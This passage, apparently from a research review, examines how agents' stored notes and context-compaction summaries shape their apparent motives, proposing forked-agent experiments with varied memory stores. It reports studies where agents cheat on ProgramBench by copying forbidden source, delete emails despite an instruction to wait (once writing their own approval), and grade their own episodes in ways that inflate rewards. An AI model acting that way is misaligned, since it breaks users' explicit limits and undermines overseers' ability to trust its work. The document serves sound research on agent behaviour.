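The contrast between models suggests that readiness to follow notes is itself a disposition. In the everyday-life scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 79% of episodes with notes and Fable 5 in 5%. Both went through the same chores with the same instructions, so their weights must account for much of the gap. An agent that sticks to moths for ten days may therefore be showing a readiness to follow its notes rather than an interest in moths.

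This disposition can vary with the kind of note, though. Fable 5 mostly resisted notes about permissions and test repairs, but after reading notes from users who wanted harsher criticism, it claimed to find flaws in 54% of sound arguments, up from at most 4%.

These comparisons are also confounded because each model read its own notes. A low rate could mean that a model writes careful notes or that it reads them skeptically. GPT-5.6 is an example of the first possibility. Only 15% of its permission notes stated a standing rule, compared with 69–94% for the Claude models. Even so, its priority notes roughly doubled its rate of unsafe actions, from 15% to 31%, in the coding scenarios that called for asking the user.

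A researcher can separate how models read notes from how they write them by giving different models the same note. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), a study of how models learn from accidents, included such a test. Each of 256 invented tasks had two tools, and a log visible to the model showed that one was clearly more reliable. One memory item was an instruction, with no reason given, to use the worse tool first on every run. It increased use of the worse tool by 55 percentage points in Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51 in Qwen 3.8 Max, but had almost no effect in seven of the eleven models. All the models read the same instruction, so these differences come from how they read it.

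The main part of the study shows a chance event becoming a rule. In a scripted earlier run, an agent chose the better tool, but the tool failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model chose a tool for the next run. It chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson in memory, compared with 0.4% with an irrelevant fact in memory. Sessions in both conditions had the same log and knew about the failure, so the lesson added no evidence. The effect ranged from zero in Claude Opus 5.5 to about 35 percentage points in Qwen 3.8 Max. In one of the tasks, Opus 5.5 wrote a lesson that described the failure as ordinary variance that didn't show the choice had been wrong.

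Kimi K3 never obeyed the bare directive in 1,024 attempts, yet its own lessons raised its use of the worse tool by about 12 points. A model may ignore a curt command but be persuaded by its own reasoning, so a study of free activity should use notes like the ones the model writes when checking that it follows notes at all. The effect was about 18 points when the log left unclear whether failures were independent, and about 4 points when the log made clear that they were. This comparison isn't decisive because the tasks differed, but it fits the idea that notes have more influence when the evidence leaves room for doubt, as it would on a free day, when there is hardly any evidence about what to do.

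The instruction for writing lessons also mattered. In Nakayashiki's standard version, the model received separate instructions for successes and failures, and was asked for recovery procedures after failures. A single neutral instruction, which let the model record that nothing needed to change, reduced the figure from 11.6% to 3.1%. So a scaffold that prompts an agent every evening to list its "ongoing projects" may well lead it to form projects it would not otherwise have had.

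### Imitating the record

A note can influence what an agent does even if it contains no rule. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that store past tasks together with what they did, and retrieve the most similar ones as examples. When a new task closely resembled a retrieved one, the agent's output tended to closely resemble the old output, a pattern they call experience-following. Most of their experiments used GPT-4o-mini, now a very old model, but the pattern also appeared with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

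Similar tasks often have similar right answers, so the correlation alone doesn't establish that the agents were copying. In a more convincing comparison, the researchers tested an agent that planned a car's path. They retrieved the same past tasks but replaced the agent's stored answers with correct ones. The agent performed better with the correct answers from early on, and when it stored everything it did, the gap kept growing. Its mistakes were shaping its later work, which was then stored as further examples.

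Storing every attempt made the agents perform considerably worse. An agent that answered questions about medical records got 13% right when it stored every attempt, 17% when it kept only its original examples, and 39% when it stored only attempts that matched the correct answer. The car-planning agent's success rates under the same three conditions were 32%, 41% and 51%.

Selection works in those cases because there is a correct answer to select by, which a free day lacks. Free-day studies also tend to repeat the same prompt every morning, which makes each new session nearly as similar to the stored ones as possible. If experience-following extends to open-ended choices, the standard design makes it nearly as strong as it can be.

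Moving the notes to a different place in the context window is unlikely to help. *The Compliance Trap* (2026), a study of agents whose memory conflicts with their task, found the same damage whether the memory appeared in the system prompt or at the bottom of each page the agent was viewing.

### When the results go back into memory

A loop forms when an agent records actions that an earlier note influenced. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an agent whose task rules prohibit paying for reservation changes with travel certificates. The agent tries to pay with one, and the system rejects the payment. The agent may then conclude that it took the steps in the wrong order and store advice to reorder them and try again, which leaves the forbidden payment in its notes as a recommendation. The paper calls this a self-confirmation trap. The term does not cover an accurate record that the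 payment failed.

Stored scores can have a similar effect. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that grade their own episodes and keep the grades. A grade acts like a reward once it influences which memories the agent retrieves or trusts, even though the model's weights never change. A moth agent that ends each day by recording "productive session, 9/10" is giving itself an incentive to continue.

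Deleting a bad rule may not remove its effects. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which a stored rule shapes an action, the action enters the record, and the agent later derives a new rule from that record. The error can return even if the original rule is gone. If "continue the catalogue" were removed, the moth agent would still have several days of entries from which it could easily write the same line again.

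To test the effect of stored rules, Wang and colleagues compared agents that discarded their written guidance after each task with agents that kept it. The agents that discarded it did better in all four comparisons. With Llama 4 Scout in a simulated household, the success rate was 54.7% when the agent discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it kept it. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model on these tasks, the rates were 96.0% and 92.7%.

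This shows that keeping the guidance did harm, but not that errors in old rules were causing errors in new ones. The old rules might have been a poor fit for the new tasks. The researchers also traced rules back to their sources. In most of the six settings, rules were more likely to be suspect if they were derived from the records of agents that had read a suspect rule. The researchers call this an association. A difficult group of tasks could make both the earlier and the later rules look bad without either affecting the other.

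*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed the loop for longer in a much simpler setting. An agent started with ten records of a made-up company's figures, nine of which gave the same false number. At each of 150 steps, it read eight records picked at random, answered a question about the number and added its answer to the store, where every record was kept.

Of the first 15 runs, eight ended with fewer than a third of the records false. The other seven ended with more than half false, and in six of those the share was above 93%. Three of the five models produced both outcomes from the same starting store. The state of the store after two steps predicted the outcome in 12 of the 15 runs, and its state at step 30 predicted it no better. Chen and colleagues also tried starting with three different false numbers. Whichever false number the agent happened to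 copy first tended to take up more of the store over time, while the shares of the others shrank.

These answers are about a fact, and a choice of hobby may behave differently. But the mechanism requires only that an agent become more likely to write something the more often it reads it. Averages are misleading in such a system, because hardly any run ended with a share of false records near the mean for all runs.

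### Lock-in

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of how people settle into habits with chatbots, describes path dependence as minor early choices that lead to self-reinforcing loops with major effects. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. An agent with a memory store can show an extreme form of path dependence without having any preference.

Suppose an agent on its first free morning picks one of five topics at random: moths, bridges, tides, chess or fonts. It writes a note about its choice and follows the note every later morning, so within a run it returns to the same topic 100% of the time. If a second run starts with an empty store, the chance that both runs settle on any given topic is 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25. The chance that they agree is therefore 5 × 1/25 = 20%, the same as for two random picks.

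The result barely changes if the agent sometimes ignores its note. If it follows the note on 90% of mornings and picks a topic at random on the rest, it repeats the previous day's topic with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. Two runs still choose the same topic on any given day only 20% of the time.

An agent with a real preference, by contrast, might pick moths on 75% of mornings when its store is empty, and each of the other four topics on 6.25%. Two independent picks would then agree with probability 0.75² + 4 × 0.0625², or about 58%.

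| Agent | Same topic on consecutive days | Two runs agree on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| No preference, no notes | 20% | 20% |
| No preference, follows notes on 90% of mornings | 92% | 20% |
| No preference, always follows notes | 100% | 20% |
| Prefers moths, no notes | 58% | 58% |
| Prefers moths, always follows notes | 100% | 58% |

Someone who watches a single run cannot tell the third and fifth agents apart. Extending the run from ten days to a hundred would make both look more devoted but would add no information about which one has the preference. Ten runs of ten days provide only ten observations of the preference, rather than a hundred, if the notes determine every pick after the first morning.

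Agreement between runs can also mislead, because every run starts from the same prompt. If the prompt mentions a field notebook, or the scaffold includes a folder of insect photographs, moths may be the first topic in many runs for that reason. High agreement then supports a claim only about how the weights behave with that prompt and scaffold.

Programming agents have shown something close to lock-in. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) examined whether models write code that relies on services from their own provider's ecosystem, and whether a choice made in a project's first file carries over to four later files that didn't require it. Qwen 3.6 Plus chose its provider's ecosystem in only 4.5% of first files, but when it did, the same ecosystem reappeared in the later files 77.8% of the time. Some of those projects may have suited the provider's services from the start, which would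 raise the later figure without any carry-over. A researcher who saw only the projects that began with the provider's ecosystem would think the model favored its provider, even though it nearly always starts with something else.

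## How summaries and context compaction change what an agent seems to want

Suppose the moth agent spends its free time in one long session instead of ten short ones. It writes no notes, but its context window fills several times, and each time the scaffold replaces the conversation with a summary. If a summary ends with "Next: hawk moths", the agent will probably catalogue hawk moths, even if it had been about to stop. If a user asked the agent not to touch a folder of butterfly photographs and the summary omits the request, the agent may open the folder and appear not to care what the user wants.

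### From trigger to replacement

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) that most scaffolds start compaction when the context window is 90–95% full. Others compact at fixed intervals. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues built a scaffold that lets the model decide when to compact, using a short list of conditions. Timing can matter a good deal. In one of their examples, an agent had verified the four facts it needed to name a mushroom, but a summary made at a fixed interval dropped them and the agent guessed the wrong name.

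When compaction starts, the scaffold sends the model the conversation with a summarizing prompt at the end. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the prompt used by Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent. Under that prompt, the summary should include progress so far, key decisions, the user's preferences and "What remains to be done (clear next steps)".

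Some text bypasses the summary. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, write the agent's context after compaction number t as:

X_t = P ⊕ M_t ⊕ R_t

The symbol ⊕ means that one text follows another. P is the fixed prompt, which holds the scaffold's instructions and the task, and R_t is the most recent interaction, such as the agent's last search and its results. The scaffold keeps both word for word. M_t is the new summary, which replaces everything in between:

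M_t = C(P, M_{t−1}, H_t, R_t)

C is the summarizer, usually the same model as the agent. H_t is the history since the last compaction, and M_{t−1} is the previous summary. Scaffolds differ in what they keep. In the experiments by Salle and colleagues, the summary replaced the task prompt as well as the history, so everything the agent knew about its task came from the summary.

Errors can last because each summary feeds into the next. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that a later compaction can only discard more information. That is true of information about the original conversation, but a summarizer can also add text of its own, and the next summarizer has no transcript to check it against.

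### When a summary adds an aim

Min and Chen collected 29 summarizing prompts from the official repositories and documentation of widely used agent systems. Of these, 21 include instructions to list decisions or next steps (18 cover decisions made and 17 cover next steps). They left out Claude Code because Anthropic does not publish its prompt. A model that has to list next steps will usually come up with some, so when an agent is free to choose what to do, the summarizing prompt can lead it to record a plan it had not yet made.

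To see where summary entries come from, Min and Chen ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, on 90 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna served as both agent and summarizer. A judge model checked 26,881 entries from 667 summaries and counted an entry as supported if application output or the previous summary established it. By this measure, 3.4% of exact identifiers, such as file paths, were unsupported, compared with 21.0% of decisions and 67.7% of open to-dos.

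The 67.7% of aims counted as unsupported are those that no application output established, whether or not the summarizer made them up. If the agent says it will do hawk moths next and the summarizer copies this faithfully, the entry counts as unsupported, and so does an entry that only restates the user's task. A study of motivation needs a separate label for plans that the agent stated before compaction, since those are the ones that might express an interest.

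The judge was also too strict. In a check on 300 entries, half decisions and half to-dos, it accepted only 64.2% of the entries that annotators considered supported, although 96.9% of the entries it accepted were supported. If it accepted entries in this sample at its usual rates, which average 55.7% for the two kinds, then about 84% of the entries were supported (0.557 × 0.969 / 0.642). Even if every unsupported entry was a to-do, only about a third of the to-dos were unsupported.

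The definition can also produce the opposite error: because the previous summary counts as a source, an aim invented in one summary becomes "supported" when the next summary repeats it. Researchers should therefore trace each aim back to the original transcript.

Only 20.5% of the unsupported decisions and to-dos reappeared in the next summary, but every summary contained about four of them because the summarizer kept writing new ones. An aim that appears in ten summaries in a row may have survived nine compactions, or the summarizer may have invented it ten times. If the summarizer and the agent are the same model, repeated invention is some evidence about the weights, but only about how the model responds when a prompt requires a plan. Removing the request for next steps from the prompt would show whether the plan still appears.

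Agents act on these entries. Min and Chen traced 44 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure, and set aside nine whose official solution was faulty. In 29 of the other 35, the failing action carried out a specific summary entry. Of these entries, 22 had no support in any application output, and three contradicted the outputs. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend movie titles "as per their request". The summary recorded this as a to-do to send the list of movies, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

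The 29 runs do not show that invented entries usually cause failure, because successful agents follow their summaries too. In the sample of 300, about 91% of unsupported entries were correct, nearly the same share as for supported ones. Also, nine of the 35 failures came from a single scenario.

Deleting the unsupported entries is a better test. When Min and Chen did this at every compaction, the share of AppWorld test tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved in all three runs rose from 64.3% to 73.2%. The share was 78.6% when the agent kept its full history. Deleting the entries also raised the share in three other combinations of model and benchmark, by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points. The agent, the summarizer and the wording of the remaining entries stayed the same, so the deleted entries had been affecting what the agent did.

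In one case, a user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded this as a decision to omit meditation, and in two of three runs the agent deleted the meditation line from the log. When that decision was removed from the summary, the agent set meditation to "no" in all three runs. The agent that deleted the line was following a summary that had changed the request, but an observer could mistake this for carelessness with the user's records.

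### When a summary loses a rule

Salle and colleagues tested the opposite error. They compared five ways of compacting context in OpenCode, an open-source programming agent, with four models on three sets of long tasks. In one set, ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program that it can run but whose source code it can't read. The task prompt forbids copying the original, using the internet, or submitting anything derived from the original. These rules appear only in the first message, so they stay in the agent's context after compaction only if the summary includes them.

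A judge model checked each summary for the three rules. On average, 0.92 of the three were missing from the first summary and 1.93 from the tenth, even though the summarizing prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. The models differed greatly:

| Model | Rules missing per summary, on average | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
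| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

Part of the rise over a run may come from the changing mix of models. At the lowest compaction threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run and Opus 4.6 about five times, so the later averages contain more summaries from GPT-5.3-Codex, which lost the most rules.

An agent that downloads the original source code after its tenth compaction looks indifferent to the rules, but it may no longer have any record of them. In these runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so forgetting can't explain why it started. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating could even cause the omission, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to restate it in a summary. A rule's absence from the summary therefore excuses the agent only if the rule was lost before the violation.

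Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real programming sessions in which users gave instructions along the way. They extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and checked whether the next summary preserved them. The summaries lost 19% overall, or 24.5% according to a judge from a different model family. They dropped 6.2% of requirements about what to build, 35.9% of instructions about how to work, and 36.8% of limits on what to touch. Salle and colleagues explain that the agent can recover what it is building from its files, whereas a request to leave something alone usually exists only in the conversation.

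Compaction probably makes agents look more single-minded than they are. If an agent is cataloguing moths, for example, the catalogue is saved on disk and survives every compaction, while a remark by the user or the agent that "an hour of moths is plenty" tends to disappear.

### Where the 17% figure comes from

Salle and colleagues cite a much lower survival rate from earlier work, in which user constraints such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" survived compaction about 17% of the time. The figure comes from *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which had a different title when Salle and colleagues cited it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues inserted 15 constraints into long conversations, mostly of about 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They then compacted the conversations and had a judge model check whether the constraint was still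 in the compacted version.

The 17% retention figure matches the plain average of 24 rates, from eight compaction methods each tested on three sets of conversations. The rates run from 0% to 98%. Six come from methods that write no summary, such as keeping only the last five turns, and these retained almost nothing. The 12 rates for summaries by small open-weight models average about 9%, and the six for summaries by GPT-5.4-mini average about 50%. The 17% therefore depends on this particular mix of methods and conversations, and researchers shouldn't use it as the chance that a constraint will survive in another agent.

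The email example comes from a separate experiment in the same paper. An agent had to suggest which emails to delete from a large inbox, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Wang and colleagues compacted 20 sessions and continued each one five times, each time with a different phrase such as "Keep going". The instruction survived in 25 of the 100 continuations. The agent deleted emails in 30 continuations, and in 28 of those the instruction was missing from the summary. The agent deleted no emails in any session before compaction.

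Wang and colleagues then ran the same 100 continuations with the instruction restated, and deletions fell to 13. This suggests that most of the agent's apparent disregard came from forgetting the instruction rather than indifference to it. Some disregard remained, including one case in which the agent wrote its own approval and then deleted an email.

### Comparing four versions of the same past

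A researcher can find out how much a summary contributes by giving copies of one agent different versions of its history. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, did this with two versions. They restored the state an agent had reached just before a compaction and continued it with either the original context or the summary. They switched off later compactions, so that only one could affect the result, and ran nine continuations per version. For a study of motivation, the procedure would go like this:

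1. Save the full transcript just before compaction, along with the agent's files, tools and memory store. This has to happen well before the context window is full, because the copies with full history need room to continue.
2. Prepare four versions of the past: the full history, the scaffold's default summary, a facts-only summary, and a summary that another model writes with the default prompt.
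3. Fork the agent. Give every copy the same fixed prompt, the same latest interaction and the same files, and turn off further compaction.
4. Offer every copy a real choice, for example by telling it that the rest of the session is free. Otherwise an agent halfway through a page on hawk moths will probably just finish the page.
5. Record what each copy does next, and whether it comes back to moths after doing something else.

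To produce a facts-only summary, a researcher could adapt the prompt in *FOCUS* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks. The prompt tells the summarizer to record only what the transcript established and to say where each item came from. The researcher would have to remove its instruction to say what to do next. Alternatively, the researcher could take the default summary and delete plans such as "Next: hawk moths" while keeping facts such as "The catalogue has 40 pages," much as Min and Chen deleted unsupported entries. The two summaries would then differ only in the deleted lines.

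Deleting plans also removes useful information. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that the summaries that best preserved accuracy included the agent's intentions and planned next steps. An agent with a facts-only summary might drop the catalogue because it can't easily tell where to resume. To check whether copies with that summary can still pick up their work, researchers could give them an assigned project that they should obviously continue.

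Using a summary written by another model tests whether the result depends on the summarizer. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had twelve models summarize the same agents' histories to about a tenth of their original length, then had the same model continue each task. Before compaction, that model had solved all 200 tasks in all three attempts. Afterwards, its success rate ranged from 46.0% to 68.5%, depending on which model wrote the summary. Some of the drop from 100% may come from selecting only tasks the model had always solved and from a tight limit on further actions, but neither explains the differences between summarizers.

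Chen and colleagues also found two kinds of failure that could be mistaken for motives. When a summary left out finished work, agents often repeated it until they ran out of actions. An agent cataloguing moths may therefore look devoted when it catalogues the same species twice. When a summary presented a tentative finding as settled, agents were more likely to stop early, so an agent whose summary calls the catalogue complete may look bored. The number of new pages an agent writes is a safer measure of its motivation than the hours it works.

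The line that introduces the summary should be the same in every copy. Codex CLI tells the agent that "another language model" produced the summary, even if the agent's own model did. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model was more likely to keep an answer when the answer appeared to be its own, so this line alone might weaken an agent's attachment to its catalogue.

Each summary is a random draw, so the researcher should generate more than one of each kind. Running ten continuations from each of ten summaries still tests only ten summaries. The researcher should also test several compactions, because testing only one could easily miss a rare but severe distortion. Of the 197 compactions that Min and colleagues tested, most had little effect, and only 11 lowered the agent's chance of success by more than 50 percentage points.

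Researchers should leave compaction on in some runs, since a claim that an agent's motivation persists for ten days usually covers a period with many compactions. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that repeated compaction makes behavior vary more between runs, even in an environment where agents can look up the lost information again.

An agent's behavior with its full history in context is an imperfect measure of what it wants, though it is the natural baseline for judging the effect of a summary. In one test by Wang and colleagues, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b chose between an answer that followed a constraint and one that broke it. It chose the compliant answer 46% of the time without the constraint, 65% with the constraint at the start of a full 100,000-token history, and about 98% when the constraint came right after a summary. So a model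 can neglect something that is still in its context. A summary that changes an agent's behavior may be distorting the history, or it may be drawing attention to a part the agent had been overlooking.

### Measuring the change in behavior

Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, train a small model to write summaries that leave its later behavior unchanged. Their measure, behavior distortion, also works for a model whose weights stay fixed. For a single choice it is:

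D = Σ_a π(a | summary) × log [π(a | summary) / π(a | full history)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each possible action a, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the action's probability with the summary and its probability with the full history, then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the action's probability with the summary. D is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

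Suppose the moth agent's copies choose their next activity at these rates:

| Next activity | Full history | Default summary | Facts-only summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the moths | 60% | 90% | 55% |
| Start something else | 30% | 8% | 33% |
| Stop | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| Distortion (natural logarithm) | 0 | 0.23 | 0.005 |

The default summary changes behavior considerably, and the facts-only summary hardly changes it at all. But D doesn't show the direction of a change. A summary that cut moths to 27%, with 52% starting something else and 21% stopping, would also score 0.23. Researchers should therefore also report the change in each activity, such as the 30-percentage-point rise for moths here.

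D also rises more when a summary adds an activity than when it removes one. If a summary raises the probability of bridges from 1% to 50% and the other activities shrink in proportion, D is about 1.6. If it eliminates an activity that had a probability of 50%, D is only about 0.7. A low D is therefore better evidence that the summary added no aims than that it removed none.

Jiang and colleagues compare token probabilities instead of counting activities. They let the agent continue from the summary. For each token it writes, they subtract the token's log probability given the full history from its log probability given the summary, and then average the differences. This can detect small changes from a single continuation, but the researcher needs access to the model's token probabilities. It also picks up changes in phrasing, so an agent that writes "Let's look at hawk moths" instead of "Hawk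 moths next" would show some distortion even if it did the same things.

Counting activities over many forks is easier to interpret when the claim is about motivation. The counts are noisy, so the researcher should also split the full-history copies into two random halves and calculate D between them to see how much distortion chance alone produces.

### What the patterns would mean

In the table below, "high" and "low" refer to how often copies of the agent return to the moth catalogue.

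| Full history | Default summary | Facts-only summary | Another model's summary | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High | The return doesn't depend on how the summary is written |
| Low | High | Low | High or low | The default summary created the persistence |
| Low | High | High | High | Shortening the history made the moths more prominent |
| High | High | Low | High | Plans sustained the project, or the agent couldn't resume without them |
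| High | Low | Low | Low | Compaction lost something that sustained the project |
| High | High | High | Low | The other model's summary left out or changed something important |

If the agent persists only when its summary lists next steps, the researcher should check whether the agent stated those plans before compaction. A plan that first appears in the summary is no evidence that the agent had been pursuing it. An earlier statement by the agent is better evidence, though the same agent rarely acted on the plan when it had its full history. Deleting the next steps from the summary and rerunning the fork would show whether they caused the persistence.

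When compaction makes an agent abandon its project, the reason may only be that the summary left out information about the project. The researcher can test this by restoring the missing items one at a time, as Wang and colleagues did with the instruction about emails. If an agent working on moths returns to them once the summary again mentions its unfinished key, it had forgotten the key rather than lost interest in moths. That result would support the claim that the agent persists when its memory is intact, but not that it persists through compaction.

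High rates in all four versions are the strongest evidence of persistence, because they rule out the summarizer's wording as the main cause. They don't show that the preference for moths comes from the model's weights, since every version describes a half-finished moth catalogue.

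## Choosing comparison notes: empty, neutral, partial and opposite

The most direct way to learn how an agent's notes affect its behavior is to fork the agent and give each copy a different memory store. Everything else stays the same, and retrieval is fixed so that every copy reads its whole store. If the copies then differ in behavior by more than chance would explain, the stores caused the difference.

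The contents of each store depend on which explanation the researcher wants to rule out. The agent might return to moths because a note tells it to, because its context is full of facts about moths, or because it has written down how to do the work. A long set of notes on any subject might also keep it busy, or its weights might favor moths.

| Store | What the moth agent reads | Explanation this can remove | Explanation this leaves |
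|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | All its own notes and pages | None, since this is the baseline | All of them |
| Empty | Nothing | If it still picks moths, that it needs its notes to do so | If it stops, whether it lost an aim, facts, skill or just text |
| Neutral, with matched length and form | Dated entries about the weather | That any notes would keep it on moths | Whether the aim, the facts or the skill matters |
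| From an unrelated run | Another run's notes on a bridge project | That a record of any project would lead it to moths | Which part of the moth notes matters |
| Facts without plans | "The catalogue covers tiger moths but not hawk moths" | That it returns only because a note says to | That an obvious gap invites more work |
| Plans without facts | "Continue the moth catalogue," but no pages | That the pages are what draws it back | Obedience, or, if it stops, being unable to resume |
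| Know-how only | How to sort photographs and write an identification key | If it stops, that it lost the skill | Whether the aim or the facts matter |
| Opposite aim | The same facts and know-how, with a plan to leave moths for bridges | That facts, skill or quantity of text alone decide the subject | If it returns to moths, whether it prefers them or just ignores its notes |

Researchers also need to run new copies of the agent with the intact store. The agent's original ten days are a single run, and comparing that run with many copies given a different store would mix the effect of the notes with luck.

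### Why an empty store is weak

An empty store is the right condition for measuring fresh choice, but a poor one for finding out why the notes matter. If the moth agent drops its catalogue when the store is empty, the cause may be the loss of its plan to continue, its list of species covered, or its method for telling them apart. The agent has also lost several pages of text that suggested it was partway through a task.

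Liu and Ding (2026) conclude in *What to Admit and How to Present* that comparing an assistant with and without its memory of users can establish that its behavior depends on memory, but can't identify the content responsible. In one set of 300 questions, a stored claim contradicted evidence supplied with the question. The claim misled the assistant 91.7% of the time when the memories went into its context unchanged, and never when memory was switched off. But switching memory off also cut the assistant's accuracy on questions that called for using appropriate preferences, from 66.3% to 1.0%.

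An agent can also draw conclusions from an empty store. If the scaffold instructs it to look for earlier progress and it finds nothing, it can infer that this is the first day and that it is time to start a project. Researchers can easily leave a store less empty than they intended, for example by including a blank file called "moth-catalogue", whose name reveals the subject.

### Neutral notes

Neutral notes keep the amount and form of the text but remove its relevance. For example, Hagar's houseplant memory changed how often answers cited right-leaning publishers by 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.3 to 7.0). This interval is more informative than saying there was no detectable effect, because it shows that an effect as large as the 39 points from naming a right-leaning publisher is very unlikely.

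Two models seemed to respond to the houseplant note. Claude Opus 5.5 cited sources further to the right, and Claude Fable 5.1 included the right-leaning publisher 20 percentage points more often. Hagar didn't adjust these two results for the number of comparisons. With six models and five outcomes, one or two such results would be unsurprising even if the note had no effect.

The choice of baseline can change a conclusion. Compared with no memory, a memory that the user is a Democrat moved citations leftward by 0.035 on a scale from −1 to 1, which could easily have been due to chance. Compared with the houseplant memory, the shift was 0.052, which was unlikely to be due to chance. The two estimates are close, but a researcher who saw both before picking a baseline could report either a clear shift or no clear shift, so it is better to name the baseline before running the experiment.

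### The tool-drift experiment

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether irrelevant memories about a user change the settings an assistant chooses for its tools. For example, an assistant that remembers its user skims novels might be asked to merge a large product catalogue, using a tool with a setting for how thoroughly to check the data. The reading habit has no bearing on the right setting. The paper's benchmark, MemDrift, has 105 work tasks in seven fields, including healthcare and finance. Its memories suggest one of five traits, such as impatience or thrift.

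Each model did every task under three conditions, with five trials of each:

- **No memory:** the model knew only the user's name and background.
- **Neutral memory:** it also had five or six ordinary memories from the user's private life.
- **Biased memory:** it had five or six memories from private life that suggested the trait.

The neutral memories matched the biased ones in structure, format, length and level of detail. None of the biased memories contained an instruction about the task.

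For each task, the researchers listed the settings that mattered and counted how many became worse than in the no-memory condition. Dividing by the number of settings that mattered gives a degradation rate, r. The catalogue merge had three such settings. In one trial with biased memories, checking went from "comprehensive" to "quick", duplicate detection went from "deep" to "fuzzy", and the option to save a backup stayed on, so r was 2/3. The measure of drift is the excess over the neutral condition:

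Δ = r_b − r_n

Let r_b be the average rate with biased memories and r_n the average rate with neutral ones. Across eight models, r_b ranged from 0.38 to 0.83, and r_n from 0.05 to 0.12. The difference between the two rates was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0.78, and smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at 0.33. None of the eight is among today's strongest models, and newer ones may behave differently.

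Dabas and colleagues treat r_n as the effect of having any memory at all, but it probably includes some chance variation. Two calls with no memory can also produce different settings, and some of those differences will count as worse. Subtracting r_n removes both the effect of having memory and the chance variation from the result. To find out whether neutral notes have any effect by themselves, a study would also need a second batch of no-memory trials to compare with the first.

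For the moth agent, r_b corresponds to how often copies return to moths when given their own notes, and r_n to how often they return when given neutral notes. The difference measures the total effect of the notes' content, without separating the effect of the plan from that of the facts.

### When matched notes are still unfair

The neutral memories matched the biased ones in length and form but could still differ in wording. A language model had written the biased memories with the task in view, then revised them over four attempts to make GPT-5.2 drift as much as possible. The biased memories could therefore contain words that also appeared in the tool's settings, such as "quick", while there was no reason to expect those words in the neutral memories.

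To remove this advantage, Dabas and colleagues reassigned the biased memories. Each task received a set written for a different task but suggesting the same trait, and the researchers checked that the set shared no terms with the new request and no values with the tool's settings. They tried this with two models:

| Model | Neutral | Biased, written for the task | Biased, reassigned | Share of excess that remained |
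|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 41% |

Both models still drifted, so the trait itself had an effect. But in GPT-5.4, more than half of the excess depended on the memories having been written for that task. A researcher who compared only the original biased and neutral sets would have greatly overestimated the trait's effect.

A study of free activity can have the same problem. If the prompt mentions a folder called "specimens", moth notes will share that word with the prompt, unlike weather notes. Reassignment suggests a remedy: giving the agent moth notes from a run with a differently worded prompt and seeing how much of the effect remains.

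Neutral notes should also avoid suggesting character traits that could affect other tasks. In MemDrift, a habit of eating or reading quickly carried over to the handling of business data. Weather notes that describe weeks of patient, careful measurement might similarly encourage an agent to persist with whatever it does next, including a task about moths.

A few biased notes left in a neutral store can make it a poor comparison. In the tasks about impatience, the researchers kept the number of memories constant and varied how many were biased. Gemini 3.1 Pro's degradation rate was 0.07 when all the memories were neutral and 0.88 when a quarter were biased, almost the same as when all were. GPT-5.4's rate rose more gradually. With a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro, one or two overlooked lines about moths might have nearly as much effect as the whole notebook.

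Telling the model to ignore irrelevant notes works less well than removing them. When Dabas and colleagues instructed GPT-5.4 to judge each memory's relevance and ignore the irrelevant ones, its degradation rate fell from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above its neutral rate of 0.07.

All these rates measure how susceptible the models are, not how often drift happens in ordinary use. The tasks came from a search for bad cases, and the researchers didn't estimate how common such cases are.

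### Notes that work like instructions

The tool-drift study also examined the activations of one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. For each trait, such as impatience, the researchers compared the model's activations under a system prompt to embody the trait with those under a system prompt to embody the opposite. They used the average difference as the direction for that trait.

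They then removed those instructions and gave the model only the memories. Just before the model chose a setting, biased memories moved its activations along the same direction as the explicit instruction had. For all five traits, biased memories moved the activations further than neutral memories did.

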